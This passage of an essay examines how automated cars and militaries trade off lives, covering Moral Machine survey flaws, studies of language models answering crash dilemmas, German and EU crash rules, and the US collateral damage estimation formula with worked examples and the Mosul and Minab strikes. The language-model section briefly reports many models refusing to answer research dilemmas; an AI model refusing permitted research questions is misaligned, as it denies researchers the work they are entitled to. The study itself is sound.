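Every character in the game was certain to live or die, and the car always identified children and adults correctly. Awad and colleagues conceded that this was technologically unrealistic but defended it as necessary to keep the project manageable. The simplification is reasonable for a study of which features people care about. But like the trolley cases, the game leaves out the probabilities that a planner weighs on every journey, and the researchers wrote that harm is more commonly possible than inevitable. The 39.61 million decisions therefore don't show whether people would want the car to brake or swerve in the worked example above.

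The players were also volunteers. Among those who gave their details, 27 percent were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. The sample's large size does not make it representative. The standard error for the effect of age was 0.0008, but that measures only the random variation among people who chose to play. Some national results are based on little more than 100 players.

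Awad and colleagues reweighted their American players to match the population by gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. They also noted that countries culturally closer to the United States had preferences closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49, which careless clicking would be unlikely to produce. Bigman and Gray used samples that roughly matched the two national populations, and the preferences in their forced choices went in the same direction as those in the game. The unrepresentative sample of players therefore seems to have distorted the results less than the missing option did. However, reweighting cannot account for people who refused to play, and they may be the most strongly opposed to ranking victims at all.

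### From what people prefer to what a car may do

Even if a survey without these defects found that most people wanted cars to spare the young, it would not follow that cars should do so. Awad and colleagues made a practical argument for considering public preferences, without asking policymakers to obey them. They argued that people will not buy automated cars or tolerate them on the roads if the rules seem repugnant, so officials who give children no priority will have to explain why and prepare for the anger when a car kills a child. They noted that the German ethics commission's 2017 rules prohibit distinctions by age, which directly conflicts with the players' preference.

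"The Moral Machine Experiment" concludes that we have an opportunity to decide as a community what is right and then have machines follow it "unerringly". This would give majority preferences more authority than they deserve, because some of them appear to reflect unfair conditions. Players in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving high-status characters. This correlation does not show that inequality caused the preference, but a car that followed national preferences would reproduce the inequality in its crash decisions. Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine a version in which players had to choose between black and white people. If the results revealed a racial bias, that would not justify building it into cars. Likewise, a majority's preference for saving high-status people does not weaken a homeless person's claim to equal protection.

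There is a stronger case for letting public opinion decide between rules that are all morally defensible. Philosophers have not settled whether a car should minimise total expected harm or protect the worst-off person, and a community that must share the roads could reasonably choose between the two. It could also decide how much speed to give up for the safety of pedestrians beside parked vans. The Moral Machine collected no opinions on these questions. It mostly measured opinion on personal features, where there are strong moral reasons to ignore a majority. The main exception is its finding about numbers, since the game and its critics' surveys both found that people want cars to save more lives.

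### The same dilemmas for language models

Carmakers are investigating whether large language models, which are trained to predict text, could help control vehicles. These models contain no explicit value for a pedestrian's life, so researchers have given them the Moral Machine's dilemmas as text and computed the same effects from their answers.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each. Most favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and many did so more strongly than people. OpenAI's GPT-4 models had effects above 0.9 on both features, against about 0.6 for the human players. Updates could reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers, with an effect of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. A company that used such a model to choose among movements could change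 whom its cars protect by installing an update, without anyone having decided to.

Larger language models tend to give answers closer to people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Takemoto treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured the distance between each model and the human average. This distance was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer to the human average. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the smaller ones. Takemoto had to rely on published estimates for the size of commercial models, and warned that the human average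 mainly reflects Western players.

A short distance shows that a model's preferences resemble those of the human players, so any doubts about those players also apply to the measure. The players favoured high-status characters by about 0.3. By Takemoto's measure, a model that ignored status would score worse than an otherwise identical model that shared the bias. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) state in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* that the human data describe what people chose and do not prescribe what machines should do.

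Jin and colleagues gave 19 models 98,440 dilemmas in 107 languages. Only three, all from Meta's Llama family, came within an average of about 0.25 of the human preference on each of six features. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, nearly always chose the same side where people were divided. Many newer models refused to choose, so the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer and had the model complete it. It is uncertain how much those completions reveal about a model that would otherwise decline. The answers also varied with the language of the question, as Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) found in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*. But Jin and colleagues saw no sign that models resembled people less in languages with fewer speakers.

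Giving a model a persona can also change its choices. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told models to answer as people with particular backgrounds. Assigning a political persona changed the models' choices sharply, although political views made little difference to the human players. Showing a dilemma as an image can also have a large effect, which is relevant to a car that relies on cameras. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. Models responded to the ratio when they read the dilemma as text, but their choices often hardly changed with it when they saw the dilemma as an image.

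All of these experiments recorded answers rather than driving behavior. They are a reason to doubt that a language model brings a stable set of human values to driving.

### Surveys about civilian deaths in war

Researchers have asked the public comparable questions about military strikes, mostly in the United States. In an experiment described in an OpenGlobalRights article on the American public and the ethics of war, respondents chose between an artillery strike that would kill 200 Afghan civilians and a door-to-door assault that would spare the civilians but result in the deaths of American soldiers. When the strike would save five soldiers, 50.5 percent preferred the assault, but when it would save 50, nearly three-quarters preferred the strike.

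About half of the respondents accepted 40 civilian deaths for each soldier saved, and about three-quarters accepted four. The Moral Machine cannot produce a figure like this because it was not designed to find the point at which people change their minds. Its players spared the larger group most of the time, whereas almost half of these respondents sacrificed a much larger group when its members were foreign. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's buyers showed a milder partiality when they imagined their families in the car. *Not Just a War Theory* reports that Americans were less willing to kill civilians when the target mattered less, which is roughly in line with the rule of proportionality, but that they strongly favoured protecting their own soldiers. Some respondents may have thought that a country owes its soldiers special protection, rather than that Afghan lives are worth less, but their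 choices alone do not show which reason they had.

Wording changes these answers as much as it changes answers about cars. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a survey in which almost two-thirds of respondents agreed that the United States should not use airstrikes if this meant killing innocent civilians. The question mentioned no soldiers or military gain that respondents could weigh against the deaths. Another experiment, on an imagined war with Iran, led the political scientist Scott Sagan and his colleagues to worry about how readily Americans would support killing civilians. A researcher who repeated the experiment reported on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019) that mentioning the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians and other victims of war, reversed the result for saturation bombing.

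Respondents also care whether civilian deaths are intended or foreseen. Inkstick describes a dissertation by a researcher named Roblin, whose six survey experiments found that support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. The Moral Machine did not test this, since the car never aimed at anyone. Roblin's results suggest that ordinary people recognise something like Foot's distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it, although they also object to deaths that an attacker merely foresees.

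For *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel because little was known about how citizens of different democracies weigh soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. These surveys sample the public of the attacking side, so Afghan villagers had no say on the 200 deaths, whereas most players of the Moral Machine could one day be the passenger or the pedestrian. The respondents also did not have to give an order. Researchers have studied military experts separately.

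Even a representative survey of everyone concerned would be hard to turn into a cut-off value. In the artillery experiment, the share of respondents who accepted the same 200 deaths rose by about 25 percentage points when the strike would save 50 soldiers instead of five. Respondents weighed the deaths against the soldiers saved, but a cut-off value counts only the expected deaths.

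## Legal limits on ranking people in a crash

Moral Machine players strongly preferred to spare the young, but German law bars driverless cars from acting on that preference. In 2021 Germany became the first country to put rules on crash choices into its road traffic law. The rules came out of the work of a commission that the federal transport minister appointed in 2016.

### The German commission

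The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its 20 rules call for cars that avoid dilemmas in the first place. When harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that this priority could go wrong, for instance if the car hit a road tanker and spilled its oil. It adopted the rule anyway because it was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

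The commission was much more reluctant to fix tradeoffs between people. Its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means treating one person's death as acceptable because it saves others. In the same rule, however, the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also forbids those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. According to the eighth rule, genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the specific situation and cannot be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way.

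The eighth rule relies on a distinction in German criminal law between an unlawful act and a culpable one. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. The commission similarly held that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but that a court looking back at the circumstances may find no culpability. It also held that such verdicts do not readily translate into general rules for software. This is a legal reason to treat a driver's judgment in an emergency differently from a tradeoff that a programmer sets months earlier.

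The commission reasoned that software can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting one victim against another, because programmers do not know who will be hurt. A program that lowers every road user's risk equally therefore also serves the interests of those it later harms. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and called the individual "sacrosanct". It suggested that this might change if several lives were already in imminent danger, and that the car should then perhaps take the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this and recommended further research.

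One reading, which removes most of the tension, lets the software choose the less harmful outcome among people already in danger but forbids it to turn the danger on someone who was safe. In the worked example, the cyclist faces no risk if the car brakes, so the car is not allowed to swerve. But this reading needs a clear line between people in danger and people who are safe, and a motion planner has only probabilities, which change several times a second.

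The commission also classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, but said the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. It compared crash software with an airbag that inflates improperly, where the same rule applies.

### The hijacked airliner

The commission's refusal to offset lives follows a ruling on Section 14(3) of the German Aviation Security Act, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that somebody intended to use as a weapon against human lives. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects human dignity, which generally prevents the state from treating a person as a mere object. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew could not escape or influence events, and that the state would be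 killing them "as a means to save others".

The judges rejected several defences of the law. They called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". It made no difference that the passengers might be doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last. The state's duty to protect people on the ground did not justify the law either, since the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means. A pilots' association also told the court that interceptor crews can learn little about events on board, even in good weather, so the order to fire might come too early and on uncertain facts.

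The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers, because attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it. It still struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament had lacked the power to enact it. The ruling concerned the use of armed forces outside war. Although parliament could not authorize killing innocent passengers in advance, the court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway, including whether to excuse them.

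TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with a member of the commission, explains why the ruling need not prevent programmers from reducing casualties. The people on the plane can be identified, while the software follows general rules written before anyone knows who the victims will be. This difference is weaker than it looks, because Section 14(3) was also a general rule, which parliament passed without knowing who would be on the plane. It might even have lowered the average citizen's risk of dying in such an attack, but the court judged it from the position of the passengers at the moment of the order to shoot.

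The certainty of death is a better reason to separate the two cases. Shooting down an airliner kills almost everyone on board, while a swerving car usually raises someone's chance of injury, as ordinary driving does. The comparison grows stronger as the cyclist's death becomes more certain. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm"), sets out a broader objection, that allowing algorithms to decide who lives or dies could amount to approving the unequal worth of human lives. Equal weights for everyone would answer much of this objection, but not the complaint of someone the car hits to spare a larger group.

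### What German law requires and leaves open

The 2021 act covers vehicles that drive themselves, without constant human supervision, in approved operating areas. They must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists these duties as current law in May 2026.

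Parliament did not adopt the commission's ban on offsetting victims. It did not tell cars to save the greater number either.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds technical detail. The car must detect people, animals and objects, weigh the risks to all of them, predict their movements and carry out a suitable manoeuvre. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone else. If the car could save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it may not treat protecting those people as less important. This provision became known as the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

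In the worked example, these rules do not require the car to swerve, because swerving endangers the cyclist, but they do not clearly forbid it either. "Reducing harm" could mean lowering the total harm, which favours braking, or lowering the greatest expected harm to any one person, which favours swerving. The act does not specify which. The ban on personal characteristics does not clearly cover conduct, so a manufacturer could argue that giving a lower weight to pedestrians who cross unlawfully is legal. The Mercedes rule prevents a manufacturer from giving occupants a higher weight than other people, but not a lower one.

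Within these limits, manufacturers set the weights. The federal motor transport authority can demand access to their software and algorithms, so officials could examine the cost function if the car has a written one.

### European, British and United Nations rules

The European Union adopted very similar provisions for fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It bans weighting people by personal characteristics and forbids prioritizing people inside the vehicle over those outside. Under the regulation, the collision-avoidance strategy should also take account of road users' vulnerability. Manufacturers can still obtain European type approval for such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year, according to the parliament's research service.

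An expert group appointed by the European Commission reported in September 2020 on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group declined to give concrete solutions for every dilemma, partly because a car that minimises risk throughout its journey may have no clear point at which a dilemma begins. The group wanted the public to help settle such cases.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act does not specify how a car should divide harm between people. The statement could do so, but a standard based on careful drivers gives little guidance on a choice that they hardly ever make deliberately. United Nations Regulation 157 affects crash choices by setting strict conditions on swerving.

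| Rules | Personal features | Occupants and others | Numbers of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 (advisory) | No distinction | Those who create risks may not sacrifice the uninvolved | No offsetting, but general programming may reduce injuries |
| German act and ordinance, 2021–22 | No weighting | Others may not rank below occupants | Silent |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No weighting | Others may not rank below occupants | Silent |
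| UN Regulation 157 | Silent | Swerving must be at least as safe for everyone as braking | Silent |
| UK act, 2024 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

None of the binding rules in the table specifies whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five, the question on which survey respondents agree most.

### Is a ban on ranking also a tradeoff?

A ban on ranking victims, like Lin's rule against choosing by age, removes one reason for choosing between them. The ban may also settle how to weigh harm to one person against harm to another, depending on what the car does once that reason is removed.

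Suppose a car is heading for five people and can swerve towards one, and everyone it hits will die. Staying in the lane kills five, swerving kills one, and tossing a coin kills three on average. A ban on offsetting lives against each other removes the reason for swerving, so a car that brakes in its lane by default kills the five, four more than if it had swerved. If the five were in the next lane and the one straight ahead, the same ban would cause no additional deaths.

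This case also tests the commission's argument from timing. If the six people do not know which position each will occupy, and all positions are equally likely, each has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a one-in-six chance if it swerves. A rule to swerve therefore reduces the risk equally for all six, as the commission required. But someone who always cycles alone is more likely than the others to be the single person in the next lane. The rule may increase that cyclist's risk, and it no longer benefits all six equally.

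When the numbers and the expected harm are equal, as with one pedestrian and one cyclist, a ban on ranking leaves the software no permitted reason to prefer either person, so a default has to settle the choice. A coin toss would divide the danger evenly instead of always leaving it with the person in front, but half the time the car would turn towards someone who had been safe. The commission's rule on uninvolved people supports staying in the lane, at least when the other person is on the pavement. It is less clear whether a cyclist in traffic counts as uninvolved.

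Lin's case of the two motorcyclists is harder. Suppose each rider has a 0.5 probability of being hit if the car turns towards them, and injury severity would be 0.4 for the rider with a helmet and 0.7 for the one without. Their expected harms are 0.20 and 0.35, so a car that minimises expected harm turns towards the helmeted rider. A car that ignores helmets treats the riders as equal. If it picks between them at random, the average expected harm is 0.275, which is 0.075 more than if it always turned towards the helmeted rider, but it avoids penalising people for taking care.

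A helmet is not a personal characteristic in the way age is, so the German act may permit a car to consider it. But an elderly pedestrian is likely to be hurt worse than a young adult hit at the same speed, so an accurate estimate of severity would also take age into account. The European regulation requires manufacturers to consider vulnerability but forbids them to weight people by personal characteristics. Treating all pedestrians as more vulnerable than car occupants satisfies both requirements. Giving frail pedestrians additional protection might breach the ban, although the ban is presumably meant to prevent cars from valuing the old less.

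A ban on ranking is therefore an incomplete pre-set tradeoff, because the outcome still depends on defaults and severity estimates that legislators rarely discuss.

### Who should choose the setting?

The commission worried that a programmer's choice would deprive people of self-determination. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead, and the only way to spare them is to drive over the cliff. A human driver could decide whether to risk his own life, but in an automated car somebody else has already decided for the occupant.

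*The Ethical Knob* (Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, 2017) proposed returning the decision to the user. Before the journey, the user would set a knob between altruism, which favours other people, and egoism, which favours the occupants, with impartiality in the middle. The car would combine this setting with its estimates of probability and harm. The proposal also tries to restore to the user some of the legal position a driver would have. A driver who saves himself at someone else's expense may have a defence of necessity, but that defence is difficult to extend to a manufacturer that programs the same choice in advance. Some of this difficulty remains, because the user also sets the knob before any emergency exists.

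In *Autonomous Cars*, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argued for a mandatory setting on the grounds that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, similar in structure to the social dilemma among car buyers. Suppose each person's yearly risk is 4 units if everyone chooses an impartial setting and 6 if everyone chooses a selfish one. Someone who is selfish while the others are impartial faces 3, and someone who is impartial while the others are selfish faces 7. The selfish setting is better for each person whatever the others do, so everyone ends up at 6 instead of 4. Gogoll and Müller concluded that even people who would prefer to behave morally may choose selfishly to avoid exploitation, and that a mandatory setting which minimises everyone's risk is in the common interest.

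The argument depends on the order of those figures. If selfish settings hardly increased the total risk, a mandate would achieve little, and requiring impartial settings might deter buyers, as the earlier surveys suggested. The argument also assumes that people are exposed to roughly similar risks, which is doubtful for someone who never rides in a car. But its objection to selfish settings is convincing, because pedestrians cannot choose a setting of their own and bear much of the risk. German and European rules already exclude selfish settings for the vehicles they cover.

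The case for personal choice also weakens as driverless taxis spread, because passengers do not own the vehicles. A fleet operator would choose the setting, and it has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers. Leaving the choice to manufacturers has a similar drawback, though an authority can at least inspect their choices.

A legislature can represent pedestrians as well as customers, which is a strong reason to let it decide. But in Germany, a law that ordered cars to kill one person to save five would invite comparison with the airliner ruling. Parliament avoided that risk by not addressing the question, which left the choice to companies that face no such constitutional test when they write a cost function.

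## How collateral damage estimation produces a number

Carmakers' cost functions are rarely public, but outsiders can read a formula that American forces have used to predict civilian casualties. It appears in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, to all its services and regional commands. That version is no longer in force, and a course syllabus for analysts (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites one from July 2024. The 2015 text appears to be the latest public version, and the current rules may differ in detail.

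Militaries use collateral damage estimation to predict the harm a planned attack would do to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs presented it as a way to help commanders obey the law of war, and wrote that other considerations may outweigh the result. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly described it as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework. In the American system, though, the result also determines who may approve a strike.

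### Five questions and five levels

Before an attack, American staff have to answer five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

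The last question combines two different tasks. One is judging whether the harm is excessive, which no formula can do. The other is determining whether a higher commander must decide, mainly by comparing the casualty estimate from the fourth question with the cut-off value.

Analysts work through up to five levels to reach that number. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for anything inside it that the strike should not harm, such as homes, schools or a water supply. If they find nothing, they rate the target "low" and stop. Otherwise they rate it "high" and go on to the next level, where the hazard area is usually smaller because they assume a more specific weapon and stricter conditions for the attack.

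| Level | What the analysts do | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirm the target and search the area that almost any non-nuclear weapon could affect | Less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to a person in the open |
| 2. General analysis | Search the area for guided weapons as a class | The same |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Search the area for one particular weapon | The same |
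| 4. Refined analysis | Search again, allowing for the type of building nearby and for restrictions on the attack | Less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimate the number of civilian casualties | The cut-off value |

Suppose the target is an enemy command post in a warehouse, 62 metres from the nearest wall of a block of flats. If the hazard radius is 500 metres at Level 1, 200 at Level 2, 90 at Level 3 and 70 at Level 4 (invented figures), part of the block is inside the hazard area at all four levels, so the analysts go on to Level 5. If the block were 80 metres away, they would stop at Level 4 and would not estimate how many residents the strike might hurt.

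The analysts stop at the first level that gives an acceptable answer, whereas a car's motion planner compares all its candidate movements. If a target passes at Level 1, the attack carries no restrictions, even if one would have reduced the remaining risk further. The Joint Chiefs explained that they did not demand the strictest conditions every time because each restriction can make the mission more likely to fail and put the attacking forces in more danger, and commanders have to balance both risks against the risk to civilians. The order of the levels is therefore a tradeoff fixed in advance.

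### The risk inside a "low" estimate

The radius of the hazard area depends on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far it may land from the intended point. The Joint Chiefs divided the second part into two errors. The delivery error is the radius of the circle in which 90 percent of the weapons should land, measured from the point at which the crew aimed. The target location error is the equivalent figure for mistakes in the target's coordinates. Analysts combine them as follows:

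total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. Weapons specialists combine this with how far the weapon's effects reach, round the result up and publish it in tables as a radius, so an analyst only has to look it up.

That distance depends on the limits in the table above. At the first three levels, the weapon's effects are taken to end where a person would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The Joint Chiefs defined this person as a soldier standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. The benchmark is the same even if the people living near a target are children or are asleep in bed.

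A "low" rating therefore does not mean that nobody will get hurt. Suppose 50 people are standing just outside the hazard area and each has an 8 percent chance of a serious wound. On average, four would be seriously wounded, but the analysts would stop without recording any expected casualties. The true risk is probably lower in most cases, because the radii allow for a wide miss. Still, the limit allows some danger to civilians before anyone compares a casualty estimate with a cut-off value, and a commander who hears only "low" does not learn how much.

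At Level 4, the limit concerns buildings instead of people. Analysts assume that civilians are indoors, where walls stop most fragments and the main danger is the building collapsing on them. They look for places where the blast would cause less than 1 percent structural damage. The Joint Chiefs conceded that nobody had worked out the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations had shown that such debris was a significant hazard. They also made an exception for people whom intelligence can predict will be outside, for example at a football match or a parade, and analysts have to count those people at Level 5.

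The 10 percent and 1 percent limits resemble the maximum acceptable risk that Geisslinger and colleagues proposed for cars. The limits are public now, but they appeared in a document that the Joint Chiefs had not approved for public release.

### From floor area to casualties

A target reaches Level 5 if the analysts cannot clear it at the earlier levels. Some targets go there automatically, including any that civilians also use, any where the enemy is holding people as human shields, and any where a strike could release toxic chemicals that the planners cannot contain. For each building or outdoor place in the hazard area, the analysts then fill in one line of a worksheet with this formula:

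casualty estimate = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

They multiply the building's length, width and number of floors to find its floor area, then estimate, to the nearest 5 percent, what fraction lies inside the hazard area. They take the number of people from a table with a row for each use of a building, such as a school, a restaurant or a family home in a village, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Each regional command is responsible for its own tables, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, helps produce them. The table is blank in the public copy of the instruction.

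The casualty factor can only be 1.0 or 0.25. In effect, the analysts assume that either everyone in the affected area becomes a casualty or one person in four does. The factor is 0.25 for a building that only the outer half of the hazard radius reaches, and 1.0 if any part of the building is within the inner half. Outdoor places always get 1.0, as does the affected part of a target that civilians also use.

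The analysts add up the lines and include any known human shields who are there unwillingly or unknowingly, or whose willingness is unclear. They round the total up to a whole number. The formula doesn't depend on who the people are, so it would satisfy the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. It gives a single casualty total that combines the dead and the injured, whereas a car's planner grades the severity of each person's injury.

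### A worked estimate

The block of flats near the warehouse is 60 feet long, 50 feet wide and four floors high, so its floor area is 12,000 square feet. Half of the block lies within the Level 4 radius, so the affected area is 6,000 square feet. The inner half of the radius extends 35 metres from the warehouse, and no part of the block is that close, so the factor is 0.25. Suppose the regional table gives 5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 10 at night, and the cut-off value is 10.

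| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| People in the affected area | 30 | 60 |
| People × 0.25 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Casualty estimate, rounded up | 8 | 15 |
| Compared with the cut-off value of 10 | Within it | Above it |

The analysts rate the target "low" and add "Day attack only". "Low" means that the estimate is no higher than the cut-off value of 10, even though the analysts expect eight casualties. If the estimates for day, night and any special event all exceeded 10, they would rate the target "high", and the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless one of them had delegated it.

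The weapon, warehouse and distance are the same in both columns, so the difference in population density alone determines whether the strike needs higher approval. The estimate reaches 10 when there are 40 people in the affected half of the block, so a table entry of 7 people per 1,000 square feet instead of 5 would be enough to require higher approval for a daytime strike. Each entry describes what is normal for a type of building across a region, and the analysts may not know whether this block is crowded with displaced relatives or half empty.

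The estimate also depends on when day is taken to end. Commands can set the boundary between day and night according to local habits, but if they cannot make a responsible assessment, day lasts until the end of evening nautical twilight, when the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon. In summer, that can be about an hour after sunset. Many families would be home by then, but analysts would still use the daytime figure and estimate 8.

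Small differences in distance can also change the estimate greatly. If the block were 36 metres from the warehouse, all of it would be in the outer half of the 70-metre radius, and the daytime estimate would be 15. At 34 metres, part of the block would be in the inner half, so the factor would rise to 1.0 and the estimate to 60, although the real danger does not quadruple over two metres. The Joint Chiefs wanted a simple, repeatable method, and a formula with only two factors is quick to apply, but it produces sudden jumps like this one.

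In the opening case, the enemy commander is inside the residential building, so the target itself has a civilian use. If that building had the same 12,000 square feet and lay entirely within the radius, the table would give an estimate of 60 by day and 120 at night. But analysts may replace the table with better information. If observers had found only eight residents at home, the estimate would be eight, and the officer could decide. An actual count is better evidence than a regional average but goes out of date faster, and the Joint Chiefs accepted such a refined estimate only while observers kept their information current. If a family of four came home before the strike, the correct figure would be 12.

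The Joint Chiefs warned staff not to present a Level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count, because nobody can predict exactly who will be present. Yet commands use the estimate to determine who may approve a strike. An estimate of 10 lets the local commander decide and an estimate of 11 does not, even though they are practically the same prediction. The sharp limit is useful for allocating authority, as long as nobody concludes that the strike with the lower estimate is clearly safer.

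### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method does not cover several causes of civilian deaths. It omits people walking or driving past unless planners can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. It does not account for weapon malfunctions. It also excludes secondary explosions, in which a strike sets off ammunition or fuel stored nearby, because analysts cannot measure or predict them consistently. The radii are mostly based on rolling terrain and soft soil, and can be too small for flat, open ground.

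Debates about driverless cars focus on the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, but a casualty estimate usually leaves that person out. A car's sensors can detect the pedestrian, whereas the estimate relies on a table of floor areas, which doesn't record people passing by. Leaving pedestrians out has the same effect as a car's software failing to detect a child.

Analysts do not have to estimate collateral damage for tank guns, machine guns and similar weapons that crews fire directly at a target, although the law of war still applies. The method also does not limit self-defence, including fire in support of troops in contact with the enemy. When a chance to strike may soon pass, a forward observer or aircrew can make a quick estimate in the field, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs called this a degraded form of the procedure that can increase the risk.

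The most important limitation is that the later questions assume the first of the five was answered correctly. A footnote to that first question reads, "Operational feedback indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification." When the target is misidentified, the estimate may include the people around it but leave out the people inside, who are most at risk.

### Mosul, March 2017

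On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a single 500-pound bomb on a house in western Mosul, Iraq, to kill two Islamic State snipers on the roof. The house collapsed. United States Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, investigated and found that the strike had killed 101 civilians sheltering inside and four more next door. It concluded that the planners had not known about these civilians, and that the bomb had set off explosives that the fighters had placed in the house. Some residents denied that there had been any such explosives.

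According to the investigators, the estimate was wrong because the planners did not know that more than a hundred people were in the house and because nobody had allowed for a secondary explosion. A better density table would not have accounted for the people inside, because people taking refuge from fighting do not follow the normal habits on which such tables rely. If the residents were right, the method has a more serious problem, because the bomb alone would have caused far more destruction than the planners expected.

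### Minab, February 2026

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows what happens when the first question is answered wrongly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and described a series of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

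The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American targeting records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images suggest that builders had finished separating the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

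The 2015 instruction lists civilian schools among the categories that every American no-strike list must include, so a correct database entry should have drawn attention to the building before anyone estimated casualties. The later steps could not correct the wrong entry. Analysts use the formula for people in buildings around a target and in targets with a known civilian use. If they treat a building as purely military, the formula does not count anyone inside it, and a stricter cut-off value makes no difference.

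Under the 2015 rules, analysts who could not use imagery less than 90 days old had to tell the commander about the additional risk, but they did not have to stop. The rule helps only if someone checks the image to see whether the target is still what the database describes. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* lists outdated imagery among the causes investigators found.

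The planners also had very little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. A single reviewer who spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need 25 working weeks. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

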